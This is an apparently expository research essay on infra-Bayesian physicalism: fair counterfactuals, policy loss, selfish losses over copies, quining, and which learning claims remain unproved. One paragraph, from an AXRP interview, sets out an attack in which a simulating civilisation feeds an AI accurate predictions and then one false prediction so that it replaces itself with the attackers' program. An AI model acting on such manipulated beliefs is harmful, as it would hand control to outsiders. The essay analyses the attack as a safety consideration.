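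Suppose that in each world someone also starts a copy of the agent with false memories of two tests that showed the other colour. This copy has its own pair of levers, with the same side correct and another valued program at stake. Under the naive counterfactual, the policy determines what both copies do. In the green world, the policy must also choose the left lever after two red lights, because the deceived copy remembers red lights.

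| Lever after green / after red | Naive loss, green world | Naive loss, red world | Fair loss, green world | Fair loss, red world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left / left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Left / right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right / left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Right / right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The lowest possible naive loss is 0 in each world, so the naive losses in the table are also regrets. They add up to 1 in every row, as they did for a trap, so every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in at least one world. A policy that uses the test results correctly does no better than one that uses them backwards. The agent has all the evidence it needs, but it decides as if a memory of two red lights were as likely to be false as true.

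Kosoy and Appel's remedy is the fair counterfactual (Definition 1.5), which holds the agent to its policy only on some histories:

Cπ(fair) = {(y, α) ∈ elΓ : Gʸ(h) = π(h) for every h in H(y, α)}

A history h belongs to H(y, α) if it meets two conditions:

1. Wherever h records that the agent took action a after a shorter history g, every y′ in α satisfies G^y′(g) = a.
2. Some complete history that begins with h is consistent with y, given what h says about the outputs of programs.

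The first condition requires that the universe actually ran the agent at every earlier step and that the agent actually chose the actions it remembers. In the green world, no copy of the agent ever chose an action after a single red light. The deceived copy's memories skip that step, so the agent takes no responsibility for what this copy does. The copy may pull either lever, and in the worst case it pulls the wrong one, which adds 0.5 to the loss of every policy. That 0.5 is now the lowest achievable loss in both worlds, and "left after green, right after red" achieves it in both, so its regret is zero.

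On AXRP, Filan asked whether sleep or general anaesthesia would break the chain. Kosoy answered that neither would, because the chain consists of actions and observations, and if these resume where they left off, nothing is missing.

The second condition concerns a computer on which the agent can run programs and read the results. If the agent asks for 7 × 9 and the screen shows 16, the history is inconsistent with any y in which the answer is 63. The agent takes no responsibility for what it does after such a wrong result. Without this condition, the agent couldn't learn from a calculation, because it would also have to plan for copies of itself with faulty computers.

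The protection against false memories is limited, because Definition 1.5 requires the universe to have computed the earlier steps but doesn't require the observations to be genuine. In the lever example, suppose the person deceiving the copy had simulated its whole life, and had run the agent's code after the first false red light as well as after the second. The chain would then be unbroken, and the fair losses would be the same as the naive ones.

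Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. Their only result supporting it was that Cπ(fair) doesn't depend on what π would do after actions that π would never take. They hoped that regret bounds would later justify it, but haven't proved any. The need for an assumption of this kind seems less doubtful than its exact form, because *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also lists an uncorrupted memory as a requirement for formal guarantees. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the whole framework as "still somewhat tentative".

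### Policy loss

With a loss function and a counterfactual, the agent can give each policy a score. For a prior ζ over hypotheses, the policy loss is

L_pol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤_C)(L), where C = Cπ(fair)

Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) is the agent's overall belief after the bridge transform, and intersecting it with ⊤_C keeps only the contributions that give no probability to pairs outside C. Applying the result to L means taking the highest expected loss among the remaining contributions:

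L_pol(π, ζ) = max over θ of Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α)

The agent looks for the policy with the smallest L_pol.

A minimal example is an agent that makes one choice, a or b, and has two hypotheses with prior weight 1/2 each. Under the first, a screen shows the agent's choice, so the agent's code is running. Under the second, nothing physical depends on the choice. The loss is 0.2 if the code runs and returns a, 0.5 if it runs and returns b, and 1 if it doesn't run.

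| | Choose a | Choose b |
|---|---|---|
| A screen shows the choice | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nothing depends on the choice | 1 | 1 |
| Policy loss | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The second hypothesis adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the decision. The agent would still choose a even if the first hypothesis had a prior weight of one in a million. In this sense, a physicalist agent can ignore universes that don't contain it. Kosoy and Appel expect hypotheses with too many copies of the agent to lose their influence in a similar way, because if every possible history happens somewhere, the policy doesn't change which histories happen. They mention exceptions, such as a loss that depends only on actions, but consider them contrived.

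The formula has no step where the agent revises ζ after an observation. As Kosoy explains on AXRP, the formalism is updateless: the agent settles on a complete policy in advance. The agent appears to learn because its policy prescribes different actions after different histories. After two green lights, it pulls the left lever because that part of the policy makes a difference mainly in the green world. A regret bound for physicalist agents would therefore describe which policies minimize L_pol, and would depend directly on the choice of counterfactual.

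### A selfish agent with several copies

Suppose a designer already has a Cartesian loss, which assigns a number L(d) to every destiny d (Kosoy and Appel's word for a complete history up to the time horizon). To use it in a physicalist agent, the designer has to decide what happens if the universe contains several copies with different destinies, or a copy that stops partway. Definition 3.1 settles both questions with a minimum and a maximum:

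L_phys(y, α) = min over ha in X(y, α) of max over d extending ha of L(d)

X(y, α) is the set of experienced histories, each consisting of a history h from H(y, α) and an action a that the universe has computed as the agent's response to h. The maximum gives each experienced history the score of its worst possible continuation, and the minimum then selects the best of these scores.

Take an agent that first sees the colour of its room and later sees whether dinner arrives. Its Cartesian loss depends only on these two observations:

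| Room | Dinner | No dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.9 |

One copy is in a red room and gets dinner. Its history is complete and has a loss of 0.4. The other copy is in a green room, and someone switches it off before dinnertime. Its history could have continued with a loss of 0.1 or 0.9, and the definition assigns it the larger value, 0.9. The agent's overall loss is the smaller of the two copies' losses, which is 0.4.

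If the copy in the green room had stayed on and received dinner, the overall loss would have fallen to 0.1. If it had stayed on and gone hungry, the overall loss would have remained 0.4, because only the best-off copy counts. The set X also includes the early parts of both lives, but these never change the overall loss, because a shorter history has every continuation that a longer one has, and perhaps some worse ones.

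In the ordinary case, where there is a single copy and it lives to the end, L_phys equals L(d), so the physicalist agent agrees with the Cartesian one. Kosoy and Appel admit that the definition is somewhat arbitrary in other cases. It makes an early death as bad as the worst way the copy's life could have gone. This consequence of the monotonicity principle has drawn objections.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also attributes the exclusive concern with the best-off copy to that principle, and says that dropping it allows many other selfish losses. The principle rules out averaging over copies, since an extra copy with a below-average life would raise the loss, but it doesn't require considering only the best-off copy. Kosoy has said that a sum over programs would also satisfy it, and that she and Appel used a minimum because it seemed less extreme.

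### Scoring programs and finding one's own source code

So far, G has been fixed while π varied, although an agent's code determines its policy. To score the code itself, Kosoy and Appel define physicalist intelligence (Definition 1.6). Let G* be the policy that G carries out, and let ξ be a baseline probability distribution over policies. The intelligence of G is g = −log Pr[L_pol(π) ≤ L_pol(G*)], where π is a random policy drawn from ξ. With logarithms to base 2, an agent scores 10 if a random policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well. The code affects the policy losses through the fair counterfactual and, for a selfish agent, also through the loss function. Kosoy and Appel think that g can be arbitrarily high, but have not proved it.

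An agent can compute these losses only if it has its own source code, which it can get by a standard trick called quining. A quining program stores a template of its own text with one gap in it, and fills the gap with a copy of the template. This produces the program's full text, which the program can then use as data. Kosoy and Appel sketch a highly intelligent agent, a program that gets its code this way, searches through all policies by brute force, and follows one whose policy loss is within some small ε of the minimum.

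The policy losses depend on the agent's code, and what the code does depends on the policy losses. This mutual dependence causes no difficulty for a computable agent, because its code is fully written before the search begins. An agent with no finite program has no code to look up, so it would have to be a solution to an equation in which the agent appears on both sides. Kosoy and Appel see no obvious reason why such a solution should exist. This is part of why the theory has no direct counterpart of AIXI.

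Humans don't know their own source code, but Kosoy doesn't regard this as a serious problem. A person who wants to follow the theory's advice can carry out a procedure that quines itself, and so in effect run a physicalist agent in their head. If the aim is just to measure an agent's intelligence, only the person measuring it needs to know the agent's code.

Quines aren't unique. Two programmers could follow the same recipe and write programs with different texts. Each program would correctly recover its own text and search the universe for runs of it, but the two could end up with different policies. The theory therefore yields a range of recommended behaviours instead of one, and a theorem about a physicalist agent's regret would have to specify the program or hold for all such programs.

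Kosoy thinks the ambiguity may even be useful. In some decision puzzles, such as Wei Dai's three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, a particular program of this kind does worse than an agent that considers only the causal effects of its actions. A program built on a different quine might do as well as the causal agent.

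## The unproved learning claims, stated one by one

Five of Kosoy and Appel's unproved expectations are about learning. They appear in different parts of the 2021 work, and Kosoy added some detail on AXRP a few months later.

| Claim | Wording | Where it appears | How formal it is | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap experiments | If a low-cost experiment reveals the true hypothesis, "low regret should be achievable" | List of future research; repeated on AXRP | One sentence, with no definition of regret | No published proof |
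| Support for the fair counterfactual | Such theorems "would allow validating Definition 1.5" | The same list | "Validating" has no formal meaning | Waits for a theorem |
| Faster learning | Having no bridge rules "should allow for a superior learning rate" | Closing summary | Informal argument | No published proof |
| Unbounded intelligence | There should be agents "with arbitrarily high finite g" | Remark after the definition of g | The definition is formal, but only for a finite horizon | No published proof |
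| Simplicity prior | "Define a natural candidate for the Solomonoff prior" | List of future research | A task, with later sketches | No full definition |

Kosoy and Appel sorted their list by how much formal work remained. They considered the prior and the unboundedness of g more or less formalized, but thought regret bounds still needed more formalization. The claim about faster learning isn't on the list.

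### Cheap experiments for a Cartesian agent

On AXRP, Kosoy stated the claim about experiments slightly more generally. The experiment may identify the true universe or only a class of universes that contains it. If running it adds almost no loss, the agent's loss should be about the same as if it had known the answer from the start. She expected only "very simplistic" bounds of this kind.

For a Cartesian agent, the proof takes a few lines. Let the hypotheses be μ₁, …, μₙ, with all losses between 0 and 1. The experiment has cost c if, in every μᵢ, an agent that runs it and then plays as well as possible for μᵢ has a loss at most c above the minimum for μᵢ. Now compare two policies:

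- π̂ runs the experiment and then plays the best continuation for whichever hypothesis the result indicates.
- πᵢ runs the experiment, ignores the result and plays the best continuation for μᵢ.

If the result is always right, the two policies behave identically in μᵢ, so the regret of π̂ is at most c. If the result is wrong with probability at most δ, they differ only in those cases, and the difference in loss is never more than 1. Therefore

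Reg(π̂, μᵢ) ≤ c + δ

Suppose there are two hypotheses and a one-turn test that leaves the world unchanged and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The discount factor γ is 0.999. After one test, c is at most 0.001 and δ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.101. If the agent takes the majority result of seven independent tests, c rises to about 0.007 but δ falls to about 0.003, and the bound is just under 0.01. A more patient agent can run more tests for the same c, so the bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

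The bound depends mostly on the definition of c, which assumes that the experiment does no lasting damage. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents the two-environment trap as a choice between Heaven and Hell. Either first move reveals the environment, but each is fatal in one of the two. So c is 1 whichever move the agent uses as its experiment, and the bound is useless.

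The argument still works if we replace each environment with a set of environments. If the result is right with probability at least 1 − δ in every member of the set, the argument applies to each member, and so to the worst one. Any difficulty for physicalist agents must therefore have another source.

### The same proof for a physicalist agent

Kosoy and Appel give no proof for physicalist agents. The argument below is an independent reconstruction of how a proof might go. It is unpublished, and nobody working on the theory has reviewed it.

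Let L(π, Θ) be the loss of policy π when the prior puts all its weight on one hypothesis, Θ. The regret of π for Θ is L(π, Θ) minus the smallest loss that any policy achieves for Θ.

Assume a finite horizon, losses between 0 and 1, and a loss that obeys the monotonicity principle. The cost c can be defined as before, with Θᵢ in place of μᵢ.

The assumption about errors is harder to state for a physicalist agent. A Cartesian agent gets one result, but a universe can run a physicalist agent's code after a correct result in one place and after a wrong result in another. No hypothesis can meet the natural requirement that the code never runs on a genuine history (one in H(y, α)) with a wrong result, because the bridge transform never establishes that a program isn't running.

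The monotonicity principle avoids this problem. Extra computations never raise the loss, so the worst case always has as few computations running as the hypothesis allows. The agent still follows its policy in such a case, because α is larger and leaves fewer genuine histories on which it has to. So it is enough to assume that, in these minimal cases, a genuine history with a wrong result has probability at most δ.

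Now take the worst-case contribution for π̂ and discard the part that contains a genuine wrong result, which has a total probability of at most δ. In the rest, π̂ and πᵢ prescribe the same action on every genuine history. The fair counterfactual ignores all other histories, so what remains is compatible with πᵢ as well. It is also still part of the agent's belief, which contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. Discarding that part lowered the expected loss by at most δ, so

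L(π̂, Θᵢ) ≤ L(πᵢ, Θᵢ) + δ

and the regret of π̂ is again at most c + δ.

A physicalist agent looks for the policy with the smallest policy loss under its prior and isn't designed to follow π̂, so the argument needs one more step. That policy loss is the weighted sum of the losses under the separate hypotheses, so the weighted regrets of the best policy add up to at most c + δ. Under a hypothesis with prior weight ζ(i), the best policy's regret is therefore at most (c + δ)/ζ(i). If the weight is 1/1,000 and c + δ = 0.00001, regret is at most 0.01.

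The inequalities carry over, then, but they fall well short of a learning theorem, for three reasons.

**The definition of regret.** Suppose a hypothesis guarantees the agent's code only a 0.001 chance of running. In the worst case, the policy affects only a thousandth of the expected loss, so every policy has regret of at most 0.001, even one that ignores all evidence. Low regret under the usual formula could therefore mean either that the agent has learned or that it probably doesn't exist. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists a definition of physicalist regret "that admits learnability" as work still to do. Kosoy's newer definition of learning includes a factor for the probability that the agent exists.

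**The horizon.** For a fixed horizon, c + δ is a single number. If seven tests use up seven of an agent's twenty turns, c could be as high as 0.35. Learning means that regret goes to zero as the horizon grows. But Γ includes the agent's response to every possible history, so a longer horizon means a different Γ, and a hypothesis for twenty turns is a different kind of object from a hypothesis for twenty-one.

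A theory with infinite Γ would fix this. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel reported considerable progress on such a theory and hoped to publish it soon. Kosoy later found that the usual topological structure on Γ wasn't enough to define the bridge transform. In notes from a January 2023 workshop, she proposed a new structure, the profinite field space. In a permitted map between two such spaces, each output coordinate depends on finitely many inputs, and each input affects finitely many outputs. Even with a suitable Γ, someone would have to choose how the loss changes as the horizon grows, because L(y, α) is a single number, with no division into turns and no discount factor.

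**Many copies.** This example uses the selfish loss, which counts only the best-off copy of the agent. The agent sees a light that indicates the correct lever 90% of the time, then pulls a lever. Its loss is 0 if the lever is correct and 1 if it isn't. The universe runs this scene in many rooms, each with its own independent light. The best possible loss is 0, so the losses below are also regrets.

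| Rooms | Regret of following the light | Regret of doing the opposite | Chance that some light is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 50 | Practically 0 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

With fifty rooms, an agent that always does the opposite of what the evidence suggests has almost no regret, because some copy almost certainly sees a wrong light and pulls the correct lever. Low regret therefore no longer shows that the agent has learned anything. δ has also risen to 0.995, so the bound c + δ guarantees almost nothing. With more accurate tests, the same problem would appear once there were more rooms. Kosoy's newer definition explicitly allows for rare events, partly because they stop being rare when there are enough copies.

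Kosoy also described a computational version of the claim on AXRP. If the agent can run a program on its own computer without giving anything up, its loss should be about the same as if it had already known the output. This version fits the reconstruction rather well. The monotonicity principle ensures that running the program doesn't itself add to the loss, so any added loss comes only from time spent or opportunities missed. A faulty computer doesn't increase δ, because the fair counterfactual excludes histories with false outputs. But the fault still harms the agent. In the worst case, its misled copies do whatever is most harmful, and the minimum loss against which regret is measured already includes that harm.

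### Would a regret bound validate the fair counterfactual?

The reconstruction gives some idea of how much support to expect from a regret bound. At one step, it uses the fair counterfactual to treat two policies as equivalent when they differ only on histories that never really happened. The naive counterfactual doesn't treat them as equivalent, and the example of the false memories and the levers shows that regret can then stay at 0.5 even when the experiment involves no loss and is perfectly accurate.

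This is a good reason to reject the naive rule, but it doesn't single out Definition 1.5. Other rules could also ignore unreal histories but differ in what they count as real. For example, a rule might require only that the universe computed the most recent step, rather than the whole chain. That would handle the deceived copy with the levers, because its most recent step is missing.

Low regret can't be the only test of a counterfactual, either. If the agent never takes responsibility for any history, every policy has the same policy loss, so every policy has zero regret and every class is learnable. A good counterfactual must make low regret possible while still letting the agent's choice of policy affect its loss.

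Kosoy and Appel prove a result that helps with the second requirement, although they don't cite it as support for the definition. They translate ordinary Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist ones and show that, under certain conditions, a policy's loss under the fair counterfactual equals its Cartesian loss. The rule with no responsibility fails this check. A regret theorem combined with such a check would be decent evidence for Definition 1.5, but it wouldn't prove that the definition is right.

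### Faster learning without bridge rules

The argument for faster learning is that a physicalist hypothesis avoids the loss of prior weight from a bridge rule. The bound from the reconstruction roughly indicates how much this could matter. If a hypothesis of K bits has prior weight 2^−K, the bound on regret is 2^K(c + δ), so each additional bit doubles it.

Kosoy and Appel anticipate the reply that a predictor with AIXI's prior, the Solomonoff prior, would make only a limited number of extra mistakes. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of Bayesian learning as dividing trust among experts so that the total loss stays bounded. To prove the limit for a deterministic world, suppose the predictor always goes with the weighted majority of the hypotheses that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates hypotheses holding at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis starts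 with a weight of 2^−K, where K is its length in bits, and is never eliminated, so there can be at most K mistakes. If the laws of physics take 300 bits and the bridge rule another 500, including the bridge rule raises the limit from 300 mistakes to 800.

This bound assumes realizability. Kosoy and Appel also give several reasons to doubt that it settles the matter.

Acting can be much harder than predicting, as with guessing an n-bit password. A predictor sees the right answer after each mistake and can discard at least half of the remaining weight on its hypotheses, but an agent that tries a wrong password rules out only one of 2^n possibilities.

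The example proves that learning time can grow exponentially with description length, but a physicalist agent would have to guess the password too. The example also doesn't prove that the bits in a bridge rule are as hard to learn as the bits in a password. Much of a bridge rule describes how light becomes pixels, and the agent gets new pixels all the time. The agent has to do some experimenting to learn what its motor commands do, but moving an arm and watching the result usually gives far more information than a failed password guess. So the password looks like a worst case and may not be very representative.

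Kosoy and Appel also cite a regret bound by Russo and Van Roy for Thompson sampling, a method of choosing actions in bandit problems. They write that the time needed to reach a given level of regret grows with the square of the entropy, a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty. In the usual form of the bound, however, average regret is proportional to the square root of the ratio of entropy to time. The time needed would then grow only in proportion to the entropy, so a Cartesian agent with a long bridge rule would need much less time than quadratic growth implies.

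A third argument is about how bad the mistakes are, since a limit of 800 mistakes doesn't protect an agent if one of them is fatal. On AXRP, Kosoy describes an attack in which the inhabitants of a simpler universe simulate an AI from ours. They write the simulated observations somewhere that is easy to specify in the basic terms of their physics, so the bridge rule for their universe is short. If this makes the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, the AI gives it 2^100 times as much weight. The attackers keep their predictions accurate until a single false one can make the AI do something irreversible, such as replacing itself with a program of their choice. Kosoy and Appel think that such attacks are still possible against a physicalist agent, but that the simulation hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. This seems to me a real advantage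 for physicalism, but in safety rather than learning speed.

A defender of AIXI could also argue that the Solomonoff prior includes every computable hypothesis, so a Cartesian agent could discover physicalism. Kosoy and Appel reply that a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's own source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so it could not write such a hypothesis down. A computable agent could, but they cite a result that an agent scoring highly under the Solomonoff prior can't have a short description. Such an agent would therefore give physicalism very little prior weight and need a lot of data to find it. Kosoy was less categorical on AXRP. If a Cartesian agent has a computer to experiment with, the computer may be able to run a short version of the agent's code, and the hypothesis can refer to that version instead. She thought some Cartesian agents might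 become physicalists this way, which would reduce the advantage of starting as one without removing it.

A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule, but it must still describe how programs and physics are entangled, and that description could also be long. Kosoy proposes letting the agent's observations narrow it down. This saves the designer work, but it takes data, and the claim about learning speed concerns how much data the agent needs. The comparison also depends on how we measure the length of a physicalist hypothesis, so it can't be settled without a definition of the prior.

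### The missing prior

It is hard to find a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses that is natural in the way the Solomonoff prior arguably is for Cartesian environments. Defining some simplicity prior is easy. When Γ and Φ are finite, one can choose a language for describing hypotheses and halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description.

Kosoy has sketched two approaches. On AXRP, she suggested copying Solomonoff's construction but replacing ordinary programs with programs that can consult an oracle, a source of answers that the program doesn't compute. The hypothesis places no constraints on the oracle's answers, so a single program can describe a set of probability distributions.

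Her later sketch constructs beliefs about manifest facts directly. A hypothesis is a program that receives two computational universes, y and y′, and decides whether the physical world distinguishes them. It can query any program's output in y and y′, and it has access to random bits and to bits about which it makes no claim. It may declare the universes distinguishable only if at least one query gives different results in the two. This rule prevents a hypothesis from treating a program's output as physically revealed when nothing physical depends on that output. If y and y′ differ only in the output of a program P and the hypothesis never queries P, it can't distinguish the universes, so P isn't running.

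This design is plausible, but Kosoy offers it only as a possibility and proves nothing about it. Nobody has shown that ordinary physics has a shorter description under such a prior than physics with a bridge rule has under Solomonoff's.

### Is physicalist intelligence unbounded?

The intelligence score g also depends on the prior. Separately, the claim that g has no upper limit is false when the horizon is finite and the baseline over policies is uniform. For example, an agent with two possible actions, two possible observations and three turns has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible histories and therefore 2²¹ policies. Any one policy can reach only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 of those histories, and under the fair counterfactual, what it would do on the other 14 doesn't affect its policy loss. A random policy therefore has at least a 1 in 2⁷ chance of doing as well as the best one, so g is at most 7.

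Kosoy and Appel therefore make the claim for an infinite horizon. Their argument relies on the brute-force agent, which should score higher as ε, its allowed gap from the minimum policy loss, shrinks. This works only if near-optimal policies keep getting rarer as ε shrinks. If the loss is the same for every policy, every agent scores 0. They also suggest a simplicity prior as the baseline, which can limit g. If the baseline gives an exactly optimal policy a probability of 2^−30, then g is at most 30, however long the agent searches. A theorem would need conditions on the loss and the baseline that exclude such cases.

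Even a proof would establish less about learning than the name suggests. A high g means that few random policies do as well as the agent's under the prior as a whole. Regret can still be high under some hypotheses, and this is unavoidable in a class full of traps.

### Progress since 2021

About a year after publication, Kosoy reviewed the work and judged it still largely up to date. She had spent most of that year on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits, which are Cartesian, and hadn't made much progress on the physicalist theory's open problems. She hadn't found new problems with the theory, and it remained her best guess about naturalized induction.

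The theorems in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* concern which observations occur in a quantum world, not regret. In April 2025, Ogren wrote in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that the lack of a connection to learning theory was now "the biggest hole" in the theory. He considered regret bounds essential because any proof that an agent is safe and aligned would depend on them. Ogren credits Kosoy with all the mathematics in his post and thanks her for several rounds of feedback, so the assessment comes from inside the project, from people with no reason to understate what they had proved.

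No regret bound for physicalist agents seems to have appeared between then and October 2026. The closest result is in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses a different theory but also studies agents that are part of the universe they reason about. Each hypothesis, called a universe, describes the agent's policy and its environment together. When the agent considers an action, it rules out every universe in which it acts differently. It then picks the action that leaves the most weight on universes with high reward. If the prior gives enough weight to the true universe, including the agent itself, the agent's beliefs eventually become indistinguishable from the truth.

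That is a learning theorem for an embedded agent, but it doesn't prove any of Kosoy and Appel's claims. It assumes that the true universe is in the prior, which infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid assuming. It is also a theorem about beliefs, and accurate beliefs don't guarantee low regret, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still perfectly predict what happens to it afterward.

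## What existing regret bounds already cover

The proven regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents cover only Cartesian agents. Kosoy and Appel showed how to rewrite a Cartesian hypothesis as a physicalist one without changing any policy's loss. Together, these results show that a physicalist agent can learn some things, but only in worlds where physicalism makes no difference.

### Learning from a list of hypotheses

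The easiest case is an agent with a finite list of episodic hypotheses. Under these hypotheses, nothing carries over from one episode to the next, so there are no traps. Kosoy argued in an online discussion that such an agent can use Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, which are sets of slot machines whose payouts can change arbitrarily from round to round. Exp3 does almost as well as always playing the best single machine. Kosoy treats each hypothesis Bᵢ as a machine, and playing machine i means following the policy πᵢ with the smallest worst-case loss under Bᵢ for one episode.

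She gave only the idea, which can be worked out as follows. Let Vᵢ be that smallest worst-case loss, and suppose B₃ is true. Then π₃ would have an expected loss of at most V₃ in every episode, whatever happens within the limits of B₃. Exp3 does almost as well as always using π₃, so its total loss over N episodes is at most V₃N plus a small extra term. With n hypotheses, good adversarial algorithms keep this term to around √(nN), or √(n/N) per episode, which goes to zero as N grows. The agent may never find out which hypothesis is true, since it might settle on π₁ if π₁ happens to do even better than V₃.

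The list can also be infinite. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes a theorem that a countable class of environments is learnable if every finite part of it is. The designer gives more patient agents longer lists, but lengthens them slowly enough that regret still shrinks. This argument uses only the definition of learnability, so it also works when each hypothesis is a set of environments.

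In most real tasks, actions change the state of the world. The standard model of this is a Markov decision process, where the current state and the agent's action determine the odds of each next state. In the infra-Bayesian version, they determine only a set of possible odds. Kosoy has pointed out that a theorem by Tian and colleagues about games already covers this case, since an opponent who influences the next state plays the same role as the unpredictable part of a hypothesis. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes what is apparently the same theorem, with a regret bound that grows as N^(2/3) in the number of episodes N and as the cube root of the number of actions.

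That theorem still requires episodes. Kosoy has stated elsewhere, without giving a proof there, that infra-Bayesian agents can learn a class of finite-state hypotheses without episodes if the agent can always get from any state to any other. She adds that weaker conditions are enough, such as the agent always being able to force a return to the starting state.

### Bandits with partly unpredictable outcomes

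*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis, gives full proofs of regret bounds for a large class of bandits. In each round, the agent pulls an arm x, and an opponent, nature, picks a distribution over outcomes from a set B(x). Nature's choice can depend on the whole history, including the arm just pulled. The agent knows the set of possible hypotheses about B but not which one is true.

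The thesis uses rewards instead of losses, so the worst case is the lowest expected reward. If ν is nature's strategy and yₜ is the outcome of round t, the regret of a policy over N rounds is

Reg = N · max over x of min over ζ in B(x) of E_ζ[r(x, y)] − min over ν of E[Σ r(xₜ, yₜ)]

The first term is the most the agent could guarantee itself if it knew B, and the second is what its policy guarantees.

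One example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how many will be to the beach and how many to the cinema. The split could depend on the weather, which films are showing, or the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the split open. Ordinary bandit algorithms don't apply because they require the odds of each outcome to be fixed for a given timing. Adversarial algorithms don't apply either, because there are infinitely many timings and drivers may abruptly change their behaviour when a light gets slightly longer.

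The main theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an arm.
2. The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
4. Each hypothesis is a point in a finite-dimensional space, and the equations depend linearly on that point.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and repeatedly pulls the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially. It then removes the hypotheses that don't fit and picks again. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what nature will do under it. If the chosen hypothesis is wrong in a way that loses the agent much reward, the average outcome will eventually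 contradict it.

Up to logarithmic factors, Kosoy proves that regret is at most of order

R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C

D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of independent equations, and C is the range of possible rewards. R measures the size of the hypotheses in a suitable norm. S is small when the solutions of the equations are almost parallel to the edge of the set of possible outcomes. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound because the algorithm only pulls arms that are optimal under some hypothesis. The √N factor can't be improved in general, since regret of that order can be unavoidable even with ordinary slot machines with fixed odds.

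The second assumption excludes some simple beliefs. For example, the theorem doesn't cover the belief that a machine jams with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because that belief is an inequality. The earlier example of even and odd days fits the assumption if each round covers two days, because the hypothesis fixes one probability exactly and leaves the other open.

This restriction is hard to remove. For a family of hypotheses that each impose one linear inequality on a D-dimensional average outcome, Kosoy shows that every policy has regret of at least order N^((D−3)/(D−1)). At D = 21 the exponent is 0.9. Regret per round may still go to zero, but if it shrinks as N^(−0.1), halving it takes 1,024 times as many rounds. No exponent below 1 bounds regret for every D, even though the family looks simple. A family can therefore be formally learnable but take far too long to learn for this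 to be useful.

The thesis also gives a much better bound for hypotheses that are easy to tell apart. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts at least as much reward as the true one, but the arm it ranks best is actually a poor choice. If the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm are always at least some distance g > 0 apart, regret grows only as (log N)/g, because pulling the arm produces evidence against the false hypothesis. This result is similar to the claim about experiments that add little regret, and it is proven for Cartesian agents.

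| Hypotheses | Growth of total regret | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list, learned with Exp3 | √N | Nothing carries over between episodes |
| Games with finitely many states and actions | N^(2/3) | The game restarts after each episode |
| Bandits that meet the four assumptions | √N, up to logarithms | No lasting state and no inequalities |
| The same bandits with a gap g > 0 | log N, up to smaller factors | Hypotheses must be clearly distinguishable |

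Appel and Kosoy take a more general approach in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). A model in this framework assigns a set of outcome distributions to each action. To measure how hard a class of models is to learn, they adapt a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. Let M̄ be a reference model, such as the agent's current estimate, and let f^M(a) be the reward that action a guarantees under model M. The agent chooses a distribution p over actions, and an opponent chooses a distribution μ over models. Their "fuzzy" version of the coefficient is

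min over p of max over μ of E[max f^M − f^M̄(a)]

where the opponent must keep the average squared distance between the outcomes of M̄ and M at or below ε². The coefficient is therefore a measure of how much reward the agent might be missing because of models that its own actions barely distinguish from M̄. If it is small, any model that would make the agent's choices very costly must also produce noticeably different outcomes.

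"Fuzzy" refers to the treatment of models just outside the limit. If a model's squared distance from M̄ is 2ε², the opponent can still give it a weight of one half, so it contributes half of its regret. A sharp cutoff would exclude it. An action can also be a complete plan for an episode, so the framework isn't limited to single-step choices.

The thesis leaves reinforcement learning, where the state of the world persists, to future work. Its bounds hold only on average, and the designer has to know N in advance. Kosoy doesn't analyse how much computation the algorithm needs.

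### Translating a Cartesian hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel wanted to check that physicalism gives the usual answers for an agent that is separate from its environment. They start from a law, W, which assigns to each policy π a set W(π) of probability distributions over destinies (complete histories). A law is causal if it amounts to a fixed set of ordinary environments, from which nature picks one for the policy to interact with. The bandits above are causal.

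The only programs in the translation are the G(h), which compute the agent's actions. A computational universe y is then just a policy, since it gives an action for every history. The physical states are the destinies. The physicalist hypothesis Θ_W leaves y completely uncertain, and for each y it allows the destinies to have any distribution in W(y).

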